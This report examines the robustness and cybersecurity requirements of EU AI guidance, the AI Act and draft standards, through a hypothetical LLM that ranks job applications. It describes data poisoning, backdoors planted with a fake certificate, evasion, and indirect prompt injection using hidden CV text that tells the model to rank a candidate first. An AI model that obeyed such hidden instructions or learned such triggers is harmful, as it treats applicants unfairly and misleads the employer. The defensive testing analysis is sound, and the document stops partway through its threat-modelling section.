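# Technical robustness and safety in trustworthy AI: testing for data poisoning and adversarial inputs across the lifecycle

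## What the robustness requirement says and what adversarial data is

Technical robustness and safety is one of seven requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence published in April 2019 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel set up by the European Commission. Roughly, a system meets the requirement if it reliably does what its makers intend, even when conditions change or someone tries to make it fail. Resistance to deliberate attack is hard to test because an attacker can often choose the data the system learns from or the inputs it processes.

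Adversarial data is data that someone made or chose to cause an AI system to fail or misbehave. It can enter during training, in a downloaded component, or once the system is in use. Developers therefore have to consider it across the whole lifecycle, from design and data collection through training, testing, release, use and retraining to retirement.

### The 2019 guidelines

The expert group issued a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines are non-binding advice, but the EU AI Act has since imposed legal duties in some of the same areas, including recruitment systems.

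PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, guidance from an EU research project on data ethics, reproduces in full the paragraph that contains the core of the robustness requirement. Developers should take a preventative approach to risk, looking for possible harm before it happens. The system should "reliably behave as intended", minimize accidental harm and cause no unacceptable harm. This should still hold if the system's surroundings change, or if other agents, human or artificial, interact with it "in an adversarial manner".

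Testers can apply the word "intended" in that paragraph only if somebody has written down what the system is for, in enough detail for them to recognise a departure from it. They also need a threshold for "unacceptable", which the experts did not give. The High-Level Expert Group on AI restated the requirement in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment* (2020) and softened the wording on harm further, saying that developers should prevent it "where possible".

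The requirement has four parts:

- **Resilience to attack and security** is protection against people who would exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The experts named the data, the model and the underlying hardware and software as possible targets.
- **Fallback plan and general safety** concerns what happens when something has gone wrong. A system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or stop and ask for a human operator.
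- **Accuracy** is the ability to make correct predictions, recommendations or decisions, with some indication of how likely errors are.
- **Reliability and reproducibility** mean that a system works properly over a range of inputs and situations, and behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions.

An attack can undo any of the four, and high accuracy is no substitute for resilience. If users tamper with one input in a hundred and the system gets all of those wrong, it can still be 99% accurate overall.

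The guidelines also cover malicious data under a separate requirement, privacy and data governance, where they treat it as a matter of data integrity. Malicious data may change how a system behaves, especially if the system keeps learning from what it receives. Developers must therefore test and document their processes and data sets at each step, from planning through training and testing to deployment, and organisations that acquire a system from elsewhere must do the same. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's 2018 draft already contained this warning and advised keeping a record of everything that goes into a system. The draft was more specific than the guidelines about testing components, stating that tests should cover all inputs to the system, such as pre-trained models.

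In a company where a security team handles attacks and a data team handles data quality, both teams are responsible for a tampered training set, and each could easily assume that the other has checked it.

### A system that ranks job applications

Suppose a company receives several thousand job applications a year and uses a language model to rank them. Strangers trained the model on a very large body of text, and the company's engineers downloaded it from a public repository. The engineers then trained it further on the company's past applications, each paired with the recruiters' decision to invite or reject the applicant. When a new CV comes in, software extracts the text, the model ranks the application using that text and the job description, and the recruiters start from the top of the list. Once a year, the engineers retrain the model on the latest applications and decisions.

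Most of what shapes the system thus comes from outside the company. Outsiders made the base model, and applicants write both the files the system ranks and the files it learns from a year later. The company's own staff supply only the decisions.

Applicants are the most likely attackers because they have an obvious motive and are asked to upload a file, and some do try. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment-software firm hireEZ for text that a machine would extract but a person would not see, such as white letters on a white page or one-point type. Their detector flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text was professional content, such as a list of skills. Explicit commands to the model were rare, appearing in roughly 140 CVs in the whole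 collection, based on the published percentages.

The 1% figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Zhang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound because their detector misses some cases, but the detector also raises false alarms. On the 62,029 CVs where they compared two detectors and checked samples by hand, they estimated about 110 false alarms for the main detector and found 41 tampered CVs that it had missed. They also read 100 CVs that both detectors had passed and found no tampering, but a sample of that size can only rule out tampering in more than about 3% of such CVs.

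Hidden text in a resume does not prove that the applicant was dishonest. Free templates that already contain such text circulate online, and Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that, according to the researchers, some people may have used one unknowingly. This changes little for a tester, because the model receives the same words and whoever made the template meant them to have an effect.

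Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not examine whether the trick works, and anecdotal evidence is mixed. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) reports that Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London, received five interview invitations within days of adding a line to his CV saying that he was exceptionally well qualified. At least one recruiter then found the line and rejected him. Nobody can tell how many of the five invitations he would have received without it. Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs* (2026) reports that recruiters in the Czech Republic have also begun to encounter the practice.

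Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from a controlled experiment in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They had language models rank ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job, all with five years' experience, and then added to one CV a sentence praising the candidate. That CV rose by an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini. With a sentence telling the model to rank the candidate first whatever the CV contained, the average rise with GPT-4o-mini was 2.4 places. The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and with DeepSeek it had nearly vanished once about eight of the ten did.

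This is evidence of a mechanism, but it comes from one job, ten applicants and two models that are no longer current, and Baxi and colleagues say that the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The pattern is still uncomfortable for the company, because the trick helps an applicant most when few others use it, and counts from real CVs suggest that few people do.

### The main forms of adversarial data

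*Data poisoning* is tampering with the data a model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In the job-application system, someone with access to the archive could change "invited" to "rejected" on the records of graduates from one university. After the next retraining, the model would rate graduates of that university lower.

*Model poisoning* is tampering with a pre-trained component that others then build on. An attacker might upload an altered copy of a popular language model under a name very similar to the original's. If the company's engineers download that copy, they inherit whatever the attacker put in it, and inspecting the company's own archive will not reveal the tampering.

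A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, through poisoned data or a poisoned model, and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, the trigger. Suppose a recruitment agency invents a worthless certificate and, for a year, lists it on the CVs of its strongest candidates. The recruiters invite these people on their merits. The retrained model learns to treat the certificate as a sign of a good candidate, and the agency can now sell it to weak ones. The glossary in the 2020 list describes a backdoor attack as one that does not aim to change the system's behaviour. This is slightly misleading, because the behaviour does change, but only for inputs that carry the trigger. An accuracy test on CVs without the certificate would therefore not detect the backdoor.

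An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a trained model err, and using one is called *evasion*. The textbook case is a picture with a few altered pixels. The experts' 2018 draft mentions a system that mistakes a school bus for an ostrich after small changes to the data. The equivalent in recruitment is the CV with forty skills in white type. The page looks ordinary to a recruiter, but the model receives a description of a much better qualified person.

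*Indirect prompt injection* means instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, such as a document or web page, which the model may then follow. For example, a line of invisible text might tell the model to put a particular candidate first. The University of Edinburgh's *Case Studies in AI Ethics* (2026) distinguishes this from direct prompt injection, in which the attacker sends instructions straight to the model's provider instead of placing them in a third-party source.

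Zhang and colleagues count hidden keywords as a type of prompt injection, which they call "data injection", because the keywords enter by the same route as hidden commands. For testing, classifying them as evasion is more useful because they contain no instruction, and Zhang and colleagues found that filters designed to spot commands missed nearly all the tampered CVs.

A single file can also fall into more than one category over time. If the applicant whose CV lists forty invisible skills gets an interview, the company stores that CV with a favourable decision. The following year it becomes a training example that pairs a padded skills list with success. The applicant was only trying to get a job, but the effect on the next model is much the same as if they had tried to corrupt its training data.

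### Why learned models have this weakness

In an ordinary program somebody writes the rule. If the company wanted at least five years' experience, a programmer would type in that condition, and no applicant could alter it by applying. In machine learning the engineers supply examples, and a training procedure infers the rule. It adjusts a long list of numbers, the model's parameters θ, so as to make the average error over the training examples small:

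choose θ to minimise (1/n) · Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is one application, yᵢ is the recruiters' decision on it, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's prediction, and the loss L measures how far the prediction is from the decision. Each example adds one term to the sum, so whoever supplies an example has some influence on the finished model.

That influence can be larger than a CV's share of the sum, which is one ten-thousandth when there are 10,000 CVs. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 carry the agency's certificate and that the recruiters invited all ten. Those ten CVs are the only direct evidence of what the certificate is worth, and nothing in the other 9,990 counters them.

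The High-Level Expert Group on AI observed in its 2018 draft that mistakes in data about human behaviour become diluted in a large enough data set, since correct actions usually outnumber them, though a trace remains. This is true of errors that vary in direction, as most accidental ones do. For example, a tired recruiter might click the wrong button on a strong candidate one day and on a weak one the next, and the two mistakes roughly cancel. Errors that all skew the data in the same direction do not cancel, and an attacker will choose errors of this kind.

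Bias falls in between. Recruiters who consistently undervalue one group also produce errors that follow a pattern, and the draft contains a warning that learning algorithms follow such patterns too. In an attack, however, a person chooses the pattern and can choose another after finding out which ones the company checks for. A statistical check that catches last year's bias may well catch it again this year, but it gives less assurance against an agency that has read the test report.

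After training, an applicant can change the current model's input but not its parameters. The training examples constrain how the model behaves on similar applications, but an attacker can submit one that resembles none of them. A language model also receives the company's instructions and the applicant's CV in the same prompt. There is no guarantee that it will follow the company's instructions and treat the CV only as material to assess.

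None of this needs a bug in the usual sense. If a fault in the upload form lets an outsider read the company's database, an engineer can find and fix it. But the applicant with white text used the form exactly as the company intended, without a stolen password or forbidden access. This is why requirements against such attacks are easy to leave out. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University, treats the rules on who may read or change which data as mostly obvious. Its subtler requirements include preventing anyone from tricking a content-moderation model into deleting accounts by hiding instructions in an image.

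Repair is also harder, because the company wanted the model to give weight to a list of relevant skills, so there is no faulty line of code to remove. Conventional security is still needed to keep outsiders away from the archive. The white-text trick also depends partly on an ordinary program, the text extractor, which passes on the words but drops their colour, which would have shown that they were hidden.

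### The 2020 self-assessment list

The 2020 list, usually called ALTAI, grew out of a provisional checklist in the guidelines. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group published the final version on 17 July 2020.

The questions on attack take up less than a page. The experts first ask whether faults, attacks or misuse could make the system do damage, and whether it has a cybersecurity certificate or complies with specific security standards. They then ask whether the developers assessed the forms of attack to which the system could be vulnerable, and whether they considered data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion as possible ways in. Next they ask about measures to protect the system over its lifecycle, and about red-teaming or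 penetration testing, in which people simulate attacks with the owner's permission. Finally, they ask what users know about how long security updates will continue.

A few questions elsewhere matter to a company that retrains every year. One is whether there is a mechanism to decide when a system has changed enough to merit a new robustness review. Another is whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind its training, which is very close to the problem of the padded CV that returns as a training example.

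In its question on model inversion, the High-Level Expert Group on AI mistakenly explains the term as inferring the model's parameters. The glossary of the same document gives the usual meaning, which is abusing access to a model to infer information about the training data. Specialists generally call the other attack model extraction or model stealing. For the job-application company, model extraction could let a competitor copy the ranking model, while model inversion could let somebody recover personal details of past applicants. A test for one attack would reveal little about the company's vulnerability to the other.

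The data governance questions also have a gap. The provisional checklist of 2019 included a question about how developers were verifying that nobody had compromised their data sets. In the final list, the introduction to that requirement still mentions data integrity, but the questions beneath it cover privacy law, access to data and data-management standards. Poisoning appears only as one entry among the questions on attack, so a data team that answered just its own part of the list would not see it.

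The larger limitation is that most of the questions on attack are yes-or-no questions. When asked whether it considered data poisoning, a team that discussed it for ten minutes can say yes, and so can a team that spent a month planting fake certificates in copies of the archive and measuring how they affected each retrained model. The experts don't specify a method of attack, a number of attempts, or a failure rate above which a system should not be released. This was at least partly deliberate, since they wrote the questions to prompt reflection and invited organisations to add their own.

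The web version of the list uses the answers to chart how far the system adheres to each of the seven requirements. The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* explains that the chart is based on the organisation's own assessment and serves only to identify areas for improvement. The same page repeats the printed list's disclaimer that the expert group's members do not guarantee that a system assessed this way complies with the requirements.

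## The legal duties and standards that make the requirement testable

The 2020 list left each organisation to decide how thoroughly to look for attacks. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, makes part of the same requirement a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These are systems in the categories subject to the Act's main technical duties. One category covers software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, which includes the system that ranks CVs.

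The Act distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. The company in the example is both, since its engineers built the system and its recruiters use it. It must keep the test results itself because it has no vendor to refer an inspector to.

The legislators wrote these duties in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Companies may choose not to follow a standard, but they then have to persuade the authorities by other means that they comply.

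### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The consistency requirement matters for a company that retrains its model every year, because a good test result for the first model is weak evidence about the fourth, which was trained on three more years of CVs submitted by strangers.

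Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It creates no duty for the company, but the legislators evidently did not think settled methods already existed.

Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. If the company sold its ranking tool to other employers, it would have to report how the tool performed against hidden text as well as an accuracy figure such as 92%.

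Paragraphs 4 and 5 contain the duties on errors and attacks, but neither includes a number. Article 9, on risk management, partly makes up for this by requiring providers to test a system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The provider chooses both, and an assessor can ask why it chose them and whether it did so before seeing the results.

### Errors and attackers

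Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Providers may meet this duty through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

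The two paragraphs call for different tests. Write err(x, δ) = 1 if the system misranks application x after some change δ, and 0 if it does not. A tester concerned with errors estimates an average, while a tester concerned with attacks looks for the worst case:

errors: average of err(x, δ), with δ drawn from the changes that occur in ordinary use

attacks: maximum of err(x, δ), with δ any change that the attacker is able to make

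Suppose an unusual page layout garbles the extracted text so that the model overrates the candidate, and this happens by accident in one CV in 10,000. It adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average error rate, but an applicant who learns about the layout can use it every time.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) makes the same distinction in machine-learning terms. It connects paragraph 4 with non-adversarial robustness, such as coping with noise or gradual changes in the data, and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness.

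Some people are hard to classify as authorised or unauthorised. "Unauthorised third party" fits a hacker who breaks into the archive, but it fits an applicant less neatly, because the company invited that person to upload a file. The most sensible reading is that the company authorised people to apply, but not to manipulate the ranking. The same paragraph also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which usually arrive through the system's normal input channels.

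A test plan built only around outside attackers could miss two cases. In the first, a recruiter quietly changes decisions in the archive, but the recruiter is not clearly a third party. In the second, an applicant uses a template without knowing that it contains hidden text, so the applicant has not attempted anything. Paragraph 4 fits the second case better because it doesn't require intent.

Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. The ranking system has such a feedback loop even when nobody attacks it. Recruiters start from the top of the list, so the model affects whom they invite, and their invitations then serve as the correct answers in next year's training.

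It is less certain that the rule applies to the company. Its model learns nothing between annual retrainings, so the engineers could argue that they replace the model each year rather than letting it continue to learn. This argument is not very persuasive, because the ranking influences the next model in the same way whether the company retrains daily or yearly.

### Five kinds of vulnerability and five kinds of measure

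The last part of paragraph 5 lists the AI-specific vulnerabilities that technical solutions must address "where appropriate". Data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples (or model evasion) are on the list, along with two further entries:

- **Confidentiality attacks** include model inversion and model extraction.
- **Model flaws** are an odd entry, because a flaw is a weakness and not an attack. The Act does not define the term.

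For each of these attacks, the solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" it. The backdoor that the recruitment agency plants with its worthless certificate can illustrate how these five verbs differ.

To prevent this, the engineers could strip certificates from unknown issuers out of the training text. To detect it, they could search the archive for rare phrases that almost always go with an invitation. If they find the certificate after release, they could respond by switching back to the previous year's model, and resolve the problem by removing the certificate from the archive and retraining. "Control for", the least obvious of the five, plausibly means limiting the damage from attacks that get through. For example, recruiters could always read a random sample of low-ranked applications, so that an unnoticed backdoor does not decide every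 interview.

The five vulnerabilities and five verbs make 25 combinations. "Where appropriate" means that the company does not need a separate measure for each, but it should be able to explain why any are missing. This is more demanding than the 2020 list, because a team that had only discussed poisoning would have no measure for detecting it.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 15 is unchanged, and neither date depends on whether the standards are ready.

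Sources disagree about when the legislators adopted the amending regulation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 29 May 2026. But the text from the Council of the EU (2026) dates Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June, so "May" is probably a slip for "June". The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

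Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Suppose the company starts using its ranking system in early 2027 and retrains it each spring. Replacing the base model in 2028 would very likely count as a significant change in design. Retraining the same model on another year's applications is harder to classify, because the architecture stays the same while the behaviour may change considerably. The European Union explains in a recital, part of the regulation's introductory reasoning, that the grace period lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but does not mention retraining. Relying on this exemption would be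 risky for the company, because outsiders can influence the system's behaviour every year.

The amending regulation also adds to the AI Act a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that falls under both laws and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. According to the accompanying recital, this applies only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

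The shortcut could help a firm that sells recruitment software. It probably does not help the company in the example, which built its tool for its own use, and it does not cover accuracy or robustness to errors. The first supporting standard appeared only on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

### What the makers of general-purpose models must do

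The developer that supplies the company's base model may have duties of its own. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

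The adversarial testing in Article 55 is meant to find large-scale dangers, such as a model that helps somebody attack critical infrastructure. A developer could do all of this testing well without learning whether white text changes how job applicants are ranked. The company can use the results as background on its supplier, but they cannot replace tests of its own system.

A voluntary Code of Practice, much of which concerns organisation, describes how providers can meet these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one commitment, under which a provider must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Following the code gives no presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards give that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet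 requested any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

Article 25 is less prominent but may be more useful to the company. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Union has also added breaches of this duty to the infringements that can lead to a fine.

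On paper, the company can expect help from the developer of an open language model, but it is hard to see how this would work when thousands of firms download the model from a public repository without contacting anyone.

### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), a draft standard for Article 15(5). It covers cybersecurity problems specific to AI, but not conventional IT security. Robustness to errors under Article 15(4) is left to other standards.

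The draft leads from a description of the system to evidence about it. A provider determines the relevant circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and works out which risks matter. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the whole process. For the ranking system, the first steps might run as follows:

1. The relevant circumstances include a public upload form and yearly retraining on what arrives through it.
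2. One vulnerability is that the text extractor passes on words that no recruiter can see.
3. The corresponding threat is an applicant who hides forty skills in white type.
4. The risk is that weaker candidates take interview places from stronger ones, and the company has to judge how likely and how serious this is.

Working in this order gives every test a reason. If an assessor asks why the company tested white text but not altered photographs, the engineers can trace the choice to the fact that the system reads only text. An assessor can also start from the threats and look for any that have no test.

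The clause on measures follows the wording of Article 15(5) closely. It has a part for each of the five vulnerabilities, and each part has headings for preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling, which gives the same 25 combinations. Another part covers threats to generative models, including large language models.

Testing has its own clause, with separate headings for poisoning resistance and adversarial testing. The separation is useful because the tester changes different things in each test. To test resistance to poisoning, the engineers have to tamper with a copy of the archive, train a model on it and see what that model does. In an adversarial test, they leave the model alone and alter the CVs it reads. A company that ran only adversarial tests could release a model with a backdoor in it.

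The headings under adversarial testing cover identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about what an attacker knows. Other parts of the clause cover confidentiality, combined attacks and red-teaming, acceptance criteria, and the points in the lifecycle that trigger testing.

Under one of the draft's guiding principles, a provider may use alternative measures where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation. The company might need this exception for its base model, because it did not train the model and cannot inspect its training data. It could instead test the downloaded model's behaviour more heavily and explain why.

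This rule is reasonable in a field where techniques change quickly, but it moves part of the burden to the assessor, who has to tell a good justification from a convenient one. Small and large firms may also differ considerably in what they can reasonably attain.

The company cannot yet rely on the draft. Germany's standards body accepted comments until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC members will hold a formal vote later. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, less than eleven months before the duties apply to recruitment systems. Even after publication, the standard will give no presumption of compliance until the Official Journal cites it.

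There is good reason to expect further delay. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

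The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for the standards organisations to work more openly.

### How the definitions treat a CV with hidden text

The Act and the draft share many terms but sometimes define them differently. In Article 15(5), adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, whatever their form. CEN-CENELEC define an adversarial example more narrowly, as an input with a "small perturbation" relative to a typical or expected input that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. They illustrate this with an image containing artificial noise.

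That definition works well for pictures, where a tester can measure how much each pixel has changed. It is harder to apply to a CV because it does not specify whether to compare the visible page or the extracted text. If an applicant adds forty one-word skills in white type, the page looks the same, so a recruiter would call the change small or miss it. But the model reads only the extracted text, and the added skills make a 400-word CV 10% longer.

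The CV still counts as model evasion under the draft, because the term covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. If the hidden text is a command, the CV also counts as indirect prompt injection.

The draft's definition of data poisoning, by contrast, is broader than the Act's. The Act uses the term for attacks that try to manipulate the training data set. The draft's definition, which CEN-CENELEC adapted from a draft international standard, also includes poisoning of data used during inference (the model's ordinary use) or retrieval (looking up documents while producing an answer). The draft counts user inputs as inference data, so a tampered CV could be data poisoning as soon as the applicant uploads it, before anyone trains a model on it.

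The table applies both sets of definitions to the same applicant. Several of the entries are a matter of interpretation.

| What happens | AI Act, Article 15(5) | Draft prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant replaces a few words with synonyms that the model rates more highly | Adversarial example | Adversarial example and model evasion |
| The applicant adds forty skills in white type | Adversarial example | Model evasion; an adversarial example only if the change counts as small; arguably data poisoning |
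| The applicant hides a command to rank them first | Adversarial example, if obeying the command counts as a mistake | Indirect prompt injection; probably also model evasion |
| The company invites the applicant and later trains on the padded CV | Uncertain, since the applicant was not trying to manipulate the training data | Data poisoning |

The last row shows a weakness in the Act's wording. "Trying to manipulate" suggests that the attacker's aim matters, and this applicant only wanted an interview. The feedback-loop rule in Article 15(4) may cover the case instead. The draft's definition is easier to test against because it depends more on what happens to the data, and no test can reveal an applicant's intent.

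The label given to an attack can affect which tests a company runs. A note in the draft explains that adversarial attacks rely on adversarial examples. A team that took this literally could decide that "adversarial testing" covers only small changes to the input, and so test synonym swaps but not hidden white text. The headings of the testing clause also omit prompt injection, although the system's engineers need to test for it.

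Because the definition of data poisoning is broad, a team might upload tampered CVs to the current model, record the results as data poisoning tests and never examine a retrained model. To avoid this, the company could organise its tests by what the attacker changes and when the effect appears. It would then test the same padded CV twice, once as an application to the current model and once as a record in the archive used to train the next one.

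### Unclear terms and missing thresholds

Nolte, Rateike and Finck argue that the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity are hard to put into practice, because their legal terms do not match those of machine-learning research and the Act does not specify how to measure what it requires. The Act does not define "robustness", and the terms "appropriate", "consistently" and "as resilient as possible" do not set a specific level of performance.

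They also distinguish models from systems. Researchers mostly test models, while Article 15 regulates whole systems. In the example, the model may be easy to fool with forty extra skills, yet the system would be safe if the text extractor discarded white type. A system can also be unsafe when its model is sound but its text extractor is faulty. A published robustness score for the base model would not show whether the system was safe in either case.

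The draft standard addresses part of this criticism. It distinguishes an AI model from the system around it, and defines an adversarial example by its effect on the system. It defines "model flaw" as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits, and "control" as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. But it also introduces the terms "small" and "reasonably attainable", which companies and assessors can disagree about.

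The draft will probably not settle the question of thresholds. Its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but according to the contents list, the part on acceptance criteria takes up only part of one page. This is enough space for rules on how a provider should set its criteria, but hardly enough for maximum attack success rates for different kinds of system.

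A single limit on attack success rates for all high-risk systems would make little sense. If one hidden-text attack in twenty succeeds, the result might be a few undeserved interviews in recruitment but a death in a medical device. The serious gap is that two companies with nearly identical ranking systems could set very different limits, and an assessor would have no agreed basis for rejecting the weaker limit.

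*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (December 2025) approaches the problem from the assessor's side. It breaks the Act's requirements into smaller ones, grounds these in existing standards and recognised practice, and links them to specific verification activities. It sorts the activities by type of verification and by the part of the lifecycle they target.

For data poisoning in the ranking system, this approach would separate a check of documents and procedures, such as who can edit the archive, from a technical test of a model trained on tampered records. Neither can replace the other, because the company cannot learn from an access log how much harm ten planted CVs would do, or from a test on a copy of the archive whether somebody has already altered the original. Because the mapping is meant to apply to any technology, the company still has to choose the attacks and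 the limits itself.

### Frameworks outside the AI Act

Several other documents address the same topics, and a company that operates outside Europe may encounter them first. None of them gives a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

The OECD's AI principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, are the most general. The principle on robustness, security and safety covers a system's whole lifecycle. It applies to normal use and foreseeable misuse, which would include an applicant padding a CV. The principle helps establish that the company should have considered the problem, but a tester cannot derive a test from it.

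NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It lists adversarial examples and data poisoning among common security concerns, and under "measure" an organisation should evaluate and document the system's security and resilience. Like Article 9 of the AI Act, the framework leaves the organisation to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

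ISO/IEC 27090 is an international standard in preparation that gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It already matters in Europe because CEN-CENELEC adapted its own definitions of data poisoning and model theft from the text. CEN-CENELEC was still citing the standard as a draft in May 2026, so the wording could change in one document and not in the other.

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover AI systems from design to disposal, and one is that developers should test the security of models and systems before release. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification with an accompanying guide. The AI Standards Hub describes these documents as the basis for a full European standard, EN 304 223, which went to national standards organisations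 for comment and a vote.

A buyer of recruitment software could confuse the two standards because their names and numbers are similar. ETSI's EN 304 223 sets a baseline for AI security in general, while prEN 18282 is CEN and CENELEC's draft for Article 15(5) of the AI Act. A vendor that follows EN 304 223 may well have done useful security work, but would still have to show separately that its system meets the Act.

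## Finding where hostile data can enter the system

A padded CV, a doctored archive and a tampered download need different tests, and no company has time to try every attack in the research literature. Security engineers use a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change, to choose which attacks to test.

### Drawing up a threat model

For the ranking system, the work goes in this order:

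1. **List the assets.** These are all the data and models that can affect a ranking: the archive of past applications, the recruiters' decisions, the downloaded model, the training code, the test set, the job descriptions and the incoming CVs.
2. **Trace who can write to each one.** This includes people who write to it indirectly. The archive's access list names a few employees, but applicants fill the archive through the upload form.
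3. **Describe each plausible attacker.** State the person's goal, knowledge and reach, meaning what they can change and how much of it.
4. **Rank the attacks** by how likely they are and how much harm they would do.
5. **Choose which attacks to test**, and record why the others were left out.

The second step is easy to get wrong. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. About 72% said that third parties had no access to their training data, yet at least 42% of that group took some of the data from public sources, where a stranger could have altered it first. The job-application company would probably also say that outsiders have no access to its archive, although applicants wrote every CV in it.

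The survey also shows why the company should estimate how much of the training data an attacker could alter. Grosse and colleagues compared the survey responses with 16 academic studies of poisoning, and in 13 of those studies the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data. In an archive of 10,000 applications, that would mean at least 1,000 forged CVs. A recruitment agency might manage ten or fifty, so the company should test those amounts first.

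### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, NIST AI 100-2 E2025, March 2025) provides a vocabulary for the third step. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

They divide systems into predictive ones, which assign a label or a number, and generative ones, which produce content such as text. The ranking system uses a generative model for a predictive task, so the company needs both parts of the taxonomy. Forty invisible skills count as evasion under the predictive part, and a hidden command counts as indirect prompt injection under the generative part.

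Attacks happen during training or after deployment, and a backdoor usually needs access at both stages, first to plant the behaviour and later to submit the trigger. Only 4.7% of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues said that third parties could reach both their training data and the inputs to the finished model. In the ranking system, however, the upload form gives any agency that keeps sending candidates both kinds of access.

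Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals:

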